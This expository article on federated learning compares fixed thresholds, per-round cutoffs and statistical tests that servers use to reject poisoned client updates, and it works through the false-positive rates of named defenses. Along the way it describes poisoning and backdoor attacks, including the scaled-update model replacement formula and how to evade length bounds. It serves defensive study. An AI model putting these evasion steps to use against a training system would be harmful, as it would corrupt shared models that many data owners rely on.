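# Fixed thresholds and statistical tests for filtering malicious updates in federated learning

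## How a server filters client updates and what its errors are

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send back only the resulting change in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their motivating examples was the phone keyboard, which learns from text that people would rather not upload. The central server cannot see the data behind a change, so a participant can send a harmful one. Many defenses therefore inspect the changes before using them and discard some.

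### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current shared model, G, to n clients, the phones or hospitals taking part. Each client trains its copy on its own data and then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference is the client's update, U. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model:

G(new) = G + (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

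The next round starts from G(new). The original version, federated averaging, weights clients in proportion to their number of training examples. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, use the equal weights shown above, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

A single malicious client can control the average even when all clients have equal weight. Suppose an attacker controls one client out of 20 and wants to replace the shared model with another model, X. The attacker sends 20 × (X − G) minus the sum of the other 19 updates. Those updates then cancel out of the average, and G(new) equals X. The attacker cannot usually see the other updates, but late in training they nearly cancel one another, so sending 20 × (X − G) alone comes close. The survey *Upholding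 Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack model replacement. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a result by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one malicious client.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In untargeted poisoning, an attacker tries to make the model worse at everything or to keep training from converging. Crude methods include training on randomly relabelled examples and flipping the sign of every parameter.

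A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the model works normally until an input contains a trigger and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) used a red square, three pixels by three, in the corner of a photograph to make the model label it "automobile". Four of their 20 clients were malicious, and each poisoned 30% of its own data. With no defense, the shared model's backdoor accuracy was 99.77%. Its main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was still 90.25%, so testing it on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the backdoor.

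Attackers can poison either the training data or the model. In data poisoning, they change the training examples but otherwise train as instructed. Model poisoning gives them more control because they alter the training procedure or the finished update directly. They can scale up the update so that it outweighs the others, or try to evade filters by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the update close to what an honest client would send.

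### Score, rule and response

A filter has three parts. The score measures a property of each update, such as its length or its angle to the shared model. The decision rule uses the scores to judge whether each client is suspicious. The response is what the server does with the suspicious updates.

*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) keeps the score, the rule and the response unusually separate. The server generates synthetic samples and uses them to compute two scores for each client, an outlier score for how far its predictions lie from other clients' and an accuracy score. The rule combines a cutoff calculated from the round's outlier scores with an accuracy threshold that the operator sets in advance. The server then removes the flagged clients and weights the rest by accuracy.

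A server can remove a suspicious update, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. It can also give the update a small weight, or clip it, which means shortening it to a maximum length while keeping its direction. Abacha and colleagues replace the suspicious layers of a flagged model with the same layers from a similar trusted client, then give the result 0.3 times the normal weight. These softer responses do less harm than removal when the server misjudges an update, but they have drawbacks. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested FLTrust, a defense that weights updates by their agreement with one the server trains on its own clean data. It gave most clients, including honest ones, weights between 0.001 and 0.03, which slowed training.

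The part at issue here is the decision rule, and there are three main kinds.

- A fixed threshold is a number chosen before the round. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a filter that measures how undecided each client's model is on public data (its entropy) and discards every update above a set value.
- A round-computed cutoff comes from the scores of the current round, for example their mean plus two standard deviations.
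- A statistical test first checks whether the round's scores would be surprising if nobody were attacking.

The same score can feed any of the three.

### The two errors

A filter can reject an honest update or accept a malicious one. The table shows both errors in a round of 20 clients. Its counts are based on the average results that Abacha and colleagues report for FLAME, rounded to whole clients. FLAME is an earlier defense that groups updates by direction and rejects those outside the main group. The test again used four malicious clients and CIFAR-10 photographs.

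| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 (false positives) | 11 | 16 |
| Malicious | 4 | 0 (false negatives) | 4 |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest updates that the filter rejects, here 5 out of 16, or 31%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious updates that it accepts, here 0 out of 4. Neither rate measures the share of rejected updates that are honest, here 5 out of 9.

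In a round without attacks, the bottom row is empty, so the false-negative rate is undefined and every rejection is a mistake. If attacks are rare, most rejections can be mistakes. Suppose four clients attack in one round out of ten, and the filter has FLAME's false-positive rate in every round. Over the ten rounds, it would reject about 62 honest updates and four malicious ones.

Rejecting honest clients lowers accuracy because the model doesn't learn from their data. In the experiment behind the table, main-task accuracy fell from 90.25% without a defense to 83.24% with FLAME, though some of that drop probably comes from the noise FLAME adds to the model rather than from false positives. Snowball rejected about 14 of the 16 honest clients, and its main-task accuracy averaged 54.86% over three attacks, against 90.05% with no defense. On the red-square attack, FLShield rejected only 9.3%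 of honest clients, but it also caught only 12.5% of malicious ones, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 99.74%. A server can always bring one of the two error rates to zero by accepting every client or rejecting every client.

Papers differ in which error they call a false positive, and Krauß and Dmitrienko use both conventions in a single paper. In one experiment with 11 honest and nine malicious clients, they report that a simple clustering defense classified 10% of clients correctly, with a false-positive rate of 100% and a false-negative rate of 81%. These figures fit a defense that accepted all nine malicious updates and rejected nine of the 11 honest ones, which would make a rejected honest client a "false negative". Elsewhere they call the same error a "false positive". From here on, the false-positive rate is the share of honest updates that a filter rejects.

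### Null hypothesis, p-value and significance level

A statistical test starts from an assumption about the scores, called the null hypothesis, and measures how badly the data fit it. Suppose a server's operator knows from past rounds that 5% of honest updates are longer than some length L, and this round four of the 20 updates are longer than L. The null hypothesis is that all 20 are honest and that their lengths vary independently. If so, the number of long updates follows a binomial distribution with an average of one per round, and the probability of seeing four or more, called the p-value, is 0.016.

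The significance level is the p-value below which the test raises an alarm. The operator chooses this level beforehand, while the p-value is calculated from the data. This round triggers an alarm at a level of 0.05 but not at 0.01. Krauß and Dmitrienko use the two terms as synonyms in their main text, although their footnote defines the p-value correctly.

At a significance level of 0.05, a single test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of attack-free rounds. A p-value of 0.016 does not mean that the round has a 1.6% chance of being honest, because that chance also depends on how common attacks are and how they affect the scores. An alarm applies to the whole round, so the server needs a further step to decide which updates to remove.

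All of this depends on the null hypothesis describing honest rounds well. Suppose that one honest update in ten is longer than L, instead of one in 20. Four or more long updates would then occur in about 13% of attack-free rounds, rather than the 1.6% originally calculated, so an operator who chose a level of 0.05 would get far more false alarms than expected. The operator could not detect this error from the test alone.

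### Why an honest client can look like an attacker

Clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID) if each client's examples amount to a random draw from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as the normal condition of federated learning, since the data on one person's phone are not a random sample of everyone's data.

Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish two non-IID settings from the IID one, in which every client holds 256 photographs from each of ten classes. In the "intra-client" setting, each client has more photographs of some classes than others, but the imbalance is similar in degree across clients, so honest updates still end up at similar distances from the shared model. In the "inter-client" setting, clients' data can differ in any way, and some clients may have no photographs of a class that others have many of. They consider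 this the most realistic setting and the hardest for a filter.

It is hard for the server to tell malicious updates from honest but unusual ones because it sees only the updates, not the data behind them. Training moves the parameters towards whatever reduces error on the client's own examples. If a client has no photographs of cats, nothing stops its copy of the model from getting worse at recognising cats, and its update will point in a different direction from most others. A backdoor client's update is also odd, because the client has added triggers to its examples and changed their labels.

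A malicious update may be less unusual than some honest ones. *Coward* (2025) examines a round in which a single backdoor client's update was slightly shorter than most honest ones, while some honest clients had datasets that were both very large and very skewed. A rule that rejects long updates would have been unlikely to flag the attacker.

In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) report that their filter, FedMAST, rejected 13.5% of honest updates across six experiments. The rate was 69.2% for five of the data partitions, each the share of the data that one client holds. These five produced 6.5% of the honest updates but a third of the honest updates that were rejected. The researchers suggest that the natural variation of these partitions resembles evidence of an attack.

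A lopsided mix of labels does not seem to be the cause, although that explanation is plausible. In one run the filter rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19%, yet the most common class made up 43.3% of the five clients' data, compared with 45.9% for clients overall. The experiments do not establish what else set their updates apart. Main-task accuracy barely moved, from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the last round, so an operator watching only accuracy could miss that the server was repeatedly rejecting the same few clients.

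A server without its own clean data has little to compare an update with except other updates, past or present. Most filters therefore rely on the majority assumption, that more than half of the updates in a round are honest. With 20 clients, this allows at most nine malicious ones, the number Krauß and Dmitrienko use in their standard experiment.

The assumption has to hold in each round, and an honest majority among all clients does not guarantee that. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 14% of rounds. Non-IID data also weaken the assumption, because the honest updates may not form a tight group even when they are the majority. *GuardFed* attributes the poor results of similarity-based defenses on non-IID data to their reliance on honest updates being similar.

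### The case for tests over thresholds

Krauß and Dmitrienko built MESAS, a filter that runs statistical tests on six scores and removes updates only after a test raises an alarm. They claim that tests have two advantages over hard thresholds. First, they write that tests are "superior to hard thresholds in identifying scenarios without any attack". A hard threshold keeps rejecting honest clients in these rounds, they argue, whereas a server can run their filter in every round without hindering training. Second, they claim "application independence" for tests, which adapt to the scores they are given, while a hard threshold has to be retuned for each new application.

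The paper uses "hard threshold" loosely. It applies the term to BayBFed, a defense that computes its cutoff from the mean of the current round's scores, so the term covers cutoffs computed each round as well as fixed numbers. The paper criticizes BayBFed's developers for never testing it in a round without attacks, where it could "potentially" reject many honest clients. This criticism identifies a missing experiment but does not provide a false-positive rate.

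It is also hard to judge the claim by comparing complete defenses. MESAS differs from the others in its scores as well as its rule, and several of the others measure only one or two properties of an update. When MESAS does better, the reason may be its tests or its extra scores. A controlled comparison would change only the rule and keep the scores and the response the same.

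## Setting a fixed threshold

A filter with a fixed threshold compares a score with one number, and the hard part is choosing that number. Developers have based it on the lengths of honest updates, on geometry, on trial runs with simulated attacks and, in one case, on a theorem about false alarms.

### A bound on length

The simplest rule rejects an update U if its length exceeds a bound M:

reject U if ‖U‖ > M

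Here ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of U. The rule targets model replacement, which makes an update conspicuously long. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, called this a reasonable defense, but they assumed that the attacker knows M and stays within it. Their experiments therefore used clipping:

U(clipped) = U / max(1, ‖U‖/M)

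With n equally weighted clients, one attacker can then shift the shared model by at most M/n per round.

Sun and colleagues tried three bounds on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers. Each round had 30 clients, one of them an attacker teaching the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, while a bound of 5 failed unless the server also added random noise to the model. The attacker could shift the model by at most 0.1 per round under the bound of 3 and 0.17 under the bound of 5, which left little room for error. The researchers say they have no recipe for choosing the bound, M.

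An operator with records of attack-free rounds can use them to choose M. Setting M at the 95th percentile of the recorded update lengths should reject about 5% of honest updates, as long as later rounds resemble the recorded ones. Similarly, a server that rejected updates longer than 3 in the digit experiment would have lost at most 10% of honest updates in most rounds.

### A cosine of zero

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, took their cutoff from geometry. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own, about 100 examples, and obtains its own update, U₀. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and U₀, and uses it as a weight:

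cᵢ = (Uᵢ · U₀) / (‖Uᵢ‖ ‖U₀‖)

wᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

The server rescales every client's update to the length of U₀ and averages the results with these weights. An update whose cosine with U₀ is zero or negative gets a weight of zero, because an update with a negative cosine would undo part of what the model learned from the server's clean data.

This constant needs no tuning, and doubling an update's length doesn't change its cosine. In a test with 60% malicious clients and an attack designed against FLTrust, a digit classifier had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging had with no attack.

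The drawback is that the method depends entirely on the server's data. Cao and colleagues found that it works as long as those data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall. An honest client with unusual data may train in a direction that the server's 100 examples do not support, and its weight then drops to zero. Clients just above the cutoff get weights close to zero. This may partly explain why Krauß and Dmitrienko saw such small weights for honest clients.

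### A quorum of validating clients

*BaFFLe* applies its constant to votes instead of updates. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have the server average the round's updates first and then send the resulting model to ten randomly chosen clients, who check it on their own data. The server discards the whole round if at least q of them object:

discard the round if (number of objections) ≥ q

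Each validating client also receives the most recently accepted models. For each class, the client measures how often a model misclassifies examples of that class and how often the model wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, the changes from one model to the next form a list of 20 numbers. Honest training should change these error rates gradually, while a new backdoor tends to change the rates for one or two classes sharply. The client computes how isolated the newest list is compared with its nearest neighbours among the earlier lists, and objects if the result exceeds the average for recent accepted models. Each client's cutoff therefore changes as training proceeds, and only the quorum q is fixed.

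The quorum q must exceed the number of malicious validators, or they could block honest models by themselves. It must also be no larger than the number of honest validators who notice a poisoned model. With q = 5, four malicious validators cannot block a clean model, but if two malicious validators vote to accept a poisoned model, five of the other eight clients must notice the problem to block it.

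Andreina and colleagues tried values of q from 3 to 9 on CIFAR-10 and judged 5 to 7 safe. With q = 5 and a history of 20 model changes, the clients discarded between 2.1% and 2.9% of clean rounds and missed no poisoned ones. The history length mattered more on a handwriting dataset, where the defense missed every poisoned round with a history of 10 and none with a history of 20.

These false-positive rates are per round and come from a model that had already trained for 10,000 rounds. Early in training, honest updates change the error rates so much that the defense can wrongly flag them as attacks, so when the researchers trained a model from scratch in a separate test, they waited until round 530 to turn the defense on. Even when an alarm is correct, discarding the round also discards honest updates, nine of them if one of ten contributing clients is malicious.

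### A number tuned on simulated attacks

FedSurrogate, the defense that replaces suspicious layers, shows how much a small change in a constant can matter. It first groups updates by direction and marks those outside the main group as suspects. It then clears some of the suspects, using a score between 0 and 1 that it averages over rounds. A suspect returns to the trusted group if its score s satisfies

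s ≤ min(ζ, median score of the suspects)

Abacha and colleagues tried five values of ζ on CIFAR-10. Raising ζ clears more suspect updates, so the false-positive rate fell from 24.7% at ζ = 0.1 to 3.7% at ζ = 0.4. They report that the rate at 0.4 was 76% lower than at 0.3, which implies a rate of about 15% at 0.3. The filter still caught 99.8% of malicious updates at 0.4 but caught fewer at 0.5, so they chose 0.4.

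ζ is only partly a fixed threshold, because it caps a cutoff that otherwise comes from the suspects' median. The cutoff never exceeds that median, so the rule can clear only about half of the suspects, however high ζ is. If the grouping step wrongly marks six honest clients as suspects in an attack-free round, the rule readmits at most three of them.

The 3.7% also looks optimistic, because the false-positive rate in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results was between 5.2% and 9.1%, depending on the attack. This kind of tuning requires knowing which clients are malicious, so an operator would have to simulate attacks and hope that real ones look similar.

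Anyone implementing the rule should check whether honest clients score high or low, because the paper is inconsistent. It describes honest clients' scores as high, but the rule clears clients with low scores. The paper also says that a strong attack raises the suspects' median score, which suggests that honest clients score low.

### A constant derived from an error bound

An operator would ideally choose an acceptable false-positive rate and calculate the threshold from it. Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *LoMar*, offer a theorem that seems to allow this. Their score compares how crowded the space is around an update with how crowded it is around the update's k nearest neighbours:

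F(i) = (average density at the k neighbours of Uᵢ) / (density at Uᵢ)

An update in a sparser region than its neighbours has a small denominator and therefore a large F. An update that fits in well has an F of about 1. The theorem limits the probability that an honest update scores above a threshold ε_m:

P(F(i) > ε_m) ≤ exp( −4π(ε_m − 1)²(k + 1)²h / [k(2k + ε_m + 1)²V²] )

Here h is the bandwidth, which sets how smooth the density estimate is, and V measures the neighbourhood's volume. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of many independent inputs is likely to differ from its average when no single input can change it much.

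To turn the theorem into a threshold, set the right-hand side equal to the acceptable false-positive rate, α, and solve for ε_m. Writing A for 4π(k + 1)²h/(kV²) and r for √(ln(1/α)/A), the solution is

ε_m = 1 + 2(k + 1)r / (1 − r), provided r < 1

Suppose k = 10 and A = 300. For α = 0.05, r is about 0.1 and ε_m is about 3.4. If the theorem's assumptions held, a server that rejected every update with F above 3.4 would reject at most 5% of honest updates.

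LoMar's algorithm keeps updates with F ≥ ε and rejects those with F < ε, the opposite direction from the theorem. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) repeats the mismatch when it describes LoMar as a rival method. It calls a client malicious if F < ε, but also prints the bound on the probability that an honest client's score exceeds ε_m. Under that rule, the theorem puts an upper limit on the share of honest updates the server keeps. If at most 5% of honest updates score above ε_m, a server that rejected everything below ε_m would reject at least 95% of honest updates.

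The algorithm avoids that result only because it sets ε to the smaller of 1 and ε_m. Since the proof assumes that ε_m is greater than 1, ε always equals 1. The exponent is then zero and the bound is 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

In practice, LoMar uses a constant threshold of 1, which the theorem does not support. Li and colleagues tested several values on handwritten digits with 1,000 honest and 100 malicious clients, and 1 gave the best average accuracy. Higher values reduced overall accuracy, which they attributed to the removal of honest updates. Raising the threshold would remove more updates if the software rejects low scores, so the software may compute a score that runs in the opposite direction from the printed formula.

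The theorem could still justify a rule that rejects updates with F above ε_m, but an operator would need to rework the derivation first. The power of h derived in the appendix differs from the one in the theorem. The derivation also assumes that an update's neighbours are spread evenly around it, which is doubtful for non-IID data.

### What a constant does well

If the threshold is a true constant, such as a bound on an update's length, the server can judge each update alone, as soon as it arrives. An attacker also cannot loosen the cutoff by sending extra updates.

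A constant threshold also works without an honest majority in the round. If 20 of 30 clients are malicious and M is 3, each malicious update is still no longer than 3, but the protection is weaker because together the 20 could shift the model by as much as 2. FLTrust has a theorem that bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one for any number of malicious clients. The theorem assumes that the server's and clients' data come from the same distribution and that the loss function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks' loss functions do not meet the second condition, so the test with 60% malicious clients is better evidence for them. BaFFLe and FedSurrogate, by contrast, both assume an honest majority.

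If the length bound M is greater than the length of every honest update, the false-positive rate in an attack-free round is zero. Krauß and Dmitrienko's objection that hard thresholds keep rejecting honest clients when nobody attacks therefore applies only to constants that are too strict and to rules that always reject some of a round's updates.

### Checking a bound on a hidden update

Updates can reveal information about the data behind them. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, in which clients add random masks that cancel out when the updates are summed. The server can compute the total but cannot see any single update, which rules out most filters. BaFFLe avoids this problem by examining only the combined model. The server can also still enforce a length bound, because a client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing it.

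In 2019, Sun and colleagues called doing this efficiently an open research problem. *RoFL* (2021) added zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation, so that the server could verify that ‖U‖ ≤ M without learning anything else about the update. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client had to send 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection. Limiting the update's largest entry instead of its length reduced this to 51 megabytes.

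*PRECAD* (2021) uses two servers. The client splits its update U into two parts that each look random but add up to U, and sends one part to each server. The servers jointly check the length of U against the bound without either one learning U. They always accept a correctly clipped update and have a negligible chance of accepting one that exceeds the bound. *PINE* (2023) also checks the length of updates split in this way.

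*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still describes a trade-off between strict guarantees and the computing load on clients.

Thresholds that depend on the updates can also be checked privately. In *SLVR* (2025), several computing parties find the median length of the hidden updates and accept those shorter than a fixed multiple of it. Finding the median requires sorting the hidden lengths of all the clients' updates, whereas a constant threshold needs one comparison per client.

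### When the scale of the scores changes

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that the scale of honest clients' scores can change. In the simplest case, when a client takes one training step, its update is the learning rate times the negative gradient, the direction in which its error falls fastest. Doubling the learning rate then doubles the length of every honest update, so a limit on length that used to accept all of them may reject most.

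Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, concluded that no bound on update length chosen in advance is good for every task. They used the bound to protect privacy by limiting each person's influence, whereas a filter uses it to exclude attackers. The length of honest updates depended on the model, loss function, amount of data on each device and learning rate. Across six tasks, the fixed bounds they tested ranged from 0.22 to 135.

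Lengths also change during a training run, because gradients usually shrink as the model improves. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) notes that cutoffs calculated from gradients typically fall too. It adds that the layers of one model differ in scale, so a single cutoff cannot suit them all.

Suppose a server has 20 clients, and honest updates have lengths between 6 and 10 in round 5 but between 0.6 and 1.0 in round 100. An operator who wants to accept every honest update with a small margin might choose a threshold of 12 in round 5, or 1.2 in round 100.

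| | Honest lengths | Bound of 12 (set in round 5) | Bound of 1.2 (set in round 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 6 to 10 | accepts all honest updates | rejects all honest updates |
| Round 100 | 0.6 to 1.0 | accepts updates 12 times as long as the longest honest one | accepts all honest updates |

By round 100, the bound of 12 no longer stops model replacement. If the attacker's target model is 0.6 away from the shared model, the attacker sends that difference multiplied by 20. This update has a length of 12, so the server accepts it and the attacker can replace almost the entire model in one round.

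The bound of 1.2 rejects all 20 clients in round 5, a false-positive rate of 100%. The shared model then stays the same, so the next round's honest updates are just as long and the server rejects them too. A server that used this bound from the start would never reach the stage of training for which the bound was right. Clipping updates to the bound instead of rejecting them would let training continue, but it would shorten the round 5 updates to between 12% and 20% of their original length.

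Clipping updates to any fixed length before combining them also destroys the robustness guarantee of the method that combines them, as *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves. For example, suppose all honest clients send the same update, of length 10, and the server clips updates to a length of 1. Because the honest clients agree completely, a robust method should return their update, but after clipping it can return only a tenth of that update.

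An operator could lower the bound on a schedule. Andrew and colleagues cite earlier work in which lowering it partway through training made a language model more accurate, but they also point out that a schedule is even harder to choose than one fixed number. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) instead sets each round's clipping bound to the median update length from the previous round. The bound is then known before the updates arrive, but it still depends on what clients sent.

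A server can also apply fixed limits to a ratio. SignGuard, as Mármol Campos and colleagues describe it, divides each update's length by the median length in the round and flags the client if the ratio is outside two fixed limits. The accepted lengths then shrink as honest updates do, but the server must have the other updates before it can judge any one of them.

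## Computing the cutoff from the updates of each round

A cutoff computed from each round's updates adjusts when the scale of the scores changes. For example, a rule that compares each client with the round's average doesn't need to be retuned when honest updates shrink during training.

Comparing clients only with one another also has a drawback. These rules don't account for how similar the clients are overall, so honest scores between 0.1199 and 0.1201 can lead to the same rejections as honest scores between 0.10 and 0.14. Several of these rules reject the client with the highest score in every round, even when no one is attacking.

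### How BayBFed scores a client

In *BayBFed*, Kumari, Rieger and colleagues (2023) combined a complicated score with a simple cutoff. They argue that filters working directly on model parameters depend too much on the clients' data and the attacker's method, so their server first turns each client's parameters into a probability distribution. The server then proceeds in five steps.

1. The server writes the client's l parameters as one long list, W₁ to W_l, and uses them to revise a running summary of that client, called a Beta process. The summary has a base measure H, which starts as a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the initial shared model, and a concentration c, which controls how much the earlier H counts. At the start, c is a random whole number that averages 5. The revised values are

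 c(new) = c + l

 H(new) = [c / (c + l)] × H + (W₁ + … + W_l) / (c × l)

2. The server adds the cosine between the client's model and the shared model to every parameter. It also multiplies this cosine by the distance between the two models, which gives an error term for later use.

3. From the adjusted parameters and H, the server computes a distribution p for the client. It also computes a distribution q for each existing cluster of clients, and one for a possible new cluster.

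4. The server measures how much p differs from each q with the Jensen divergence:

 JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

 KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

5. The largest of these divergences is the client's score. It also determines the client's cluster, whose mean and standard deviation the server then updates, using the error term from step 2.

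The clusters follow a variant of the Chinese restaurant process, a model in which each new item joins an existing cluster or starts another, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Because the clusters change after every client, a client's score could depend on when it is processed. Kumari and colleagues shuffled the order of the clients in one experiment, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%.

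The cutoff is the average of the round's scores:

keep client i if sᵢ < (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This rule is based on the observation that, in the experiments, honest clients scored below the average for all clients and malicious clients scored well above it.

The paper also has a rule for duplicate scores, but its text and printed algorithm differ. In some experiments the malicious clients' scores were nearly identical, so in the text, the server rejects a client whose score already appears in the round's list. In the algorithm, the server accepts a client if its score is missing from the list or is below the average. The list already contains every client's score by then, so only the comparison with the average has any effect, and code that follows the printed algorithm lacks the protection against duplicates described in the text.

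In the reported experiments, BayBFed rejected every malicious client and no honest ones on CIFAR-10 photographs, next-word prediction and network traffic from smart devices. Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended model under attack. The filter did equally well when the share of malicious clients ranged from 20% to 50%, and when each client's photographs came from a single class.

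A second attack used unusual but natural images instead of an added trigger. BayBFed cut backdoor accuracy from 33.2% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy also fell, from 88.4% to 82.8%. One possible cause is that BayBFed rejected honest clients, but the paper does not give the two error rates for this attack.

### Why the average always rejects someone

A rule that keeps only clients with below-average scores must reject at least one client per round. If all n scores were below their average, A, their sum would be less than n × A. But the sum equals n × A by the definition of an average, so at least one score must equal or exceed A. When nobody is attacking, the rule therefore rejects at least one honest client.

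The rule is therefore certain to reject honest clients, as Krauß and Dmitrienko suspected, and it will usually reject more than one per round. If honest scores are spread symmetrically around their average, about half are above it, so the false-positive rate is about 50%. A long upper tail lowers the rate because a few very high scores pull the average up. For an exponential distribution, which has such a tail, the rate is 37%. The rate rises when the long tail is on the lower side. For example, if one client scores far below nine others that are tied, the rule rejects all nine.

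The same rule can work perfectly in a round with an attack and poorly in a round without one, as two small examples show. Equal scores here result from rounding, so the rule about duplicates does not apply.

In the first round, six honest clients score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, and four malicious clients score 0.60 each. The average is 0.312, which is above every honest score and below every malicious one, so the filter classifies every client correctly.

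In the second round, all ten clients are honest. They score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, with two clients at each value. The average is now 0.12, and only the four clients at 0.10 and 0.11 are below it. The server rejects the other six, a false-positive rate of 60%. In the first round, the server accepted clients who scored 0.12, 0.13 or 0.14 only because the attackers had raised the average.

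How high the malicious scores must be depends on how many attackers there are. Let a be the average honest score, x the highest honest score and b the average malicious score, with m malicious clients among n. The filter spares every honest client only if

b − a > (n / m) × (x − a)

In the first round, n/m is 2.5 and x − a is 0.02, so the filter keeps every honest client if the malicious scores average more than 0.17. A single attacker among the ten clients would have to score more than 0.32 for the same result, and one among 100 clients more than 2.12. The rule therefore rejects the fewest honest clients when there are many attackers and their scores are far above those of honest clients. Kumari and colleagues tested it with at least a fifth of the clients malicious in most experiments. They compare main-task accuracy with a "benign setting", which is plain averaging with no attack and no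 filter.

One BayBFed experiment comes closer to an attack-free round. Ten of the 30 clients were malicious, but they gave up on the backdoor and trained only to imitate honest clients. The filter accepted all ten and rejected three of the 20 honest clients, or 15%. If the filter rejected clients only for scoring above the average, 27 of the 30 scores were below it, and the other three were, on average, nine times as far above it as the 27 were below. BayBFed's honest scores may therefore have a long upper tail, which would put its attack-free false-positive rate well under 50%. However, one experiment is not enough to establish the rate, and clients with unusual data may be the ones in that tail round after round.

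### Removing a set number of clients

A server can also rank the clients and remove the m most suspicious. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) does this when each client has a frozen copy of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and trains only a short series of numbers placed before the caption. Before training starts, the server builds a small detector that distinguishes CLIP's internal representations of clean images from those of images with a trigger. Each client sends representations of its own images, and the server scores the client by the share that the detector flags.

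Khan and colleagues chose to rank by this share rather than compare it with a fixed threshold, so that nobody would have to tune one. However, the operator must supply m, the number of malicious clients or an upper limit on it. In their main experiments, a quarter of the clients were malicious. On a set of aircraft photographs, the filter cut backdoor accuracy from 93.9% to 7.6%, while main-task accuracy barely changed, from 32.8% to 32.1%.

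Suppose the ranking is perfect and the round has k malicious clients. The server rejects m − k honest clients if k is less than m, and accepts k − m malicious ones if k is greater. In an attack-free round it rejects m honest clients, so the false-positive rate is m/n, or 25% with the paper's default. With 32 clients, that is eight per round. An operator who sets m high to guard against a large attack will therefore reject honest clients in every round with fewer than m malicious ones.

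Ranking also ignores how large the shares are. If the detector flags only 1% to 3% of every client's images, this suggests that nobody is attacking, but the server still removes the eight clients with the highest shares. The paper also describes the ranking in two ways, by the share and by the number of flagged images. If clients send different numbers of images, ranking by number penalises those who send more, because even an accurate detector raises more false alarms on a larger collection.

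Multi-Krum, an older rule of this kind, scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and keeps a set number with the lowest scores. The original Krum keeps only one. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested both with 11 honest and nine malicious clients. Under an attack with random labels, Multi-Krum classified 75% of clients correctly, with an error rate of 45%. These figures fit a filter that kept six honest updates and rejected the other five along with all nine malicious ones. Multi-Krum also classified 75% correctly under two other untargeted attacks, as it would if it kept six honest updates each time. Krum classified 50% correctly, which fits a filter that kept one honest update and rejected the other 19.

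Computing the cutoff from each round's updates can also lower main-task accuracy. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared defenses on photographs in 100 classes, with strongly non-IID data and four malicious clients out of 20. Main-task accuracy was 52.7% when the server removed exactly the four malicious clients, and 43.6% with Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum also gave poor protection, with backdoor accuracy averaging 81.6% over six attacks. When clients' data differ this much, an honest update can easily be further from its neighbours than a malicious one.

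### Splitting every round into two groups

The server can divide the clients into two clusters by score and drop the smaller one, so the data, rather than a preset m, determine how many it drops. However, an algorithm set to find two clusters will return two even if the scores form a single clump.

K-means, a common clustering method, groups scores so that they lie as close as possible to the centres of their groups. In the attack-free round above, it can equally well separate the four lowest scores from the six highest or the six lowest from the four highest. If the server rejects the smaller cluster, it drops four honest clients either way, a false-positive rate of 40%, and with the first split these are the four that look least suspicious. This kind of rule always rejects at least one client but never more than half.

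In *AUROR*, an early defense by Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), the server first clusters the values that clients sent for each parameter separately. A parameter counts as "indicative" only if the centres of two clusters are further apart than a threshold, α. The server then clusters the clients on the indicative parameters alone and treats the larger cluster as honest and the smaller as suspicious. The threshold is a safeguard for attack-free rounds, which can end without any rejections if no parameter passes α.

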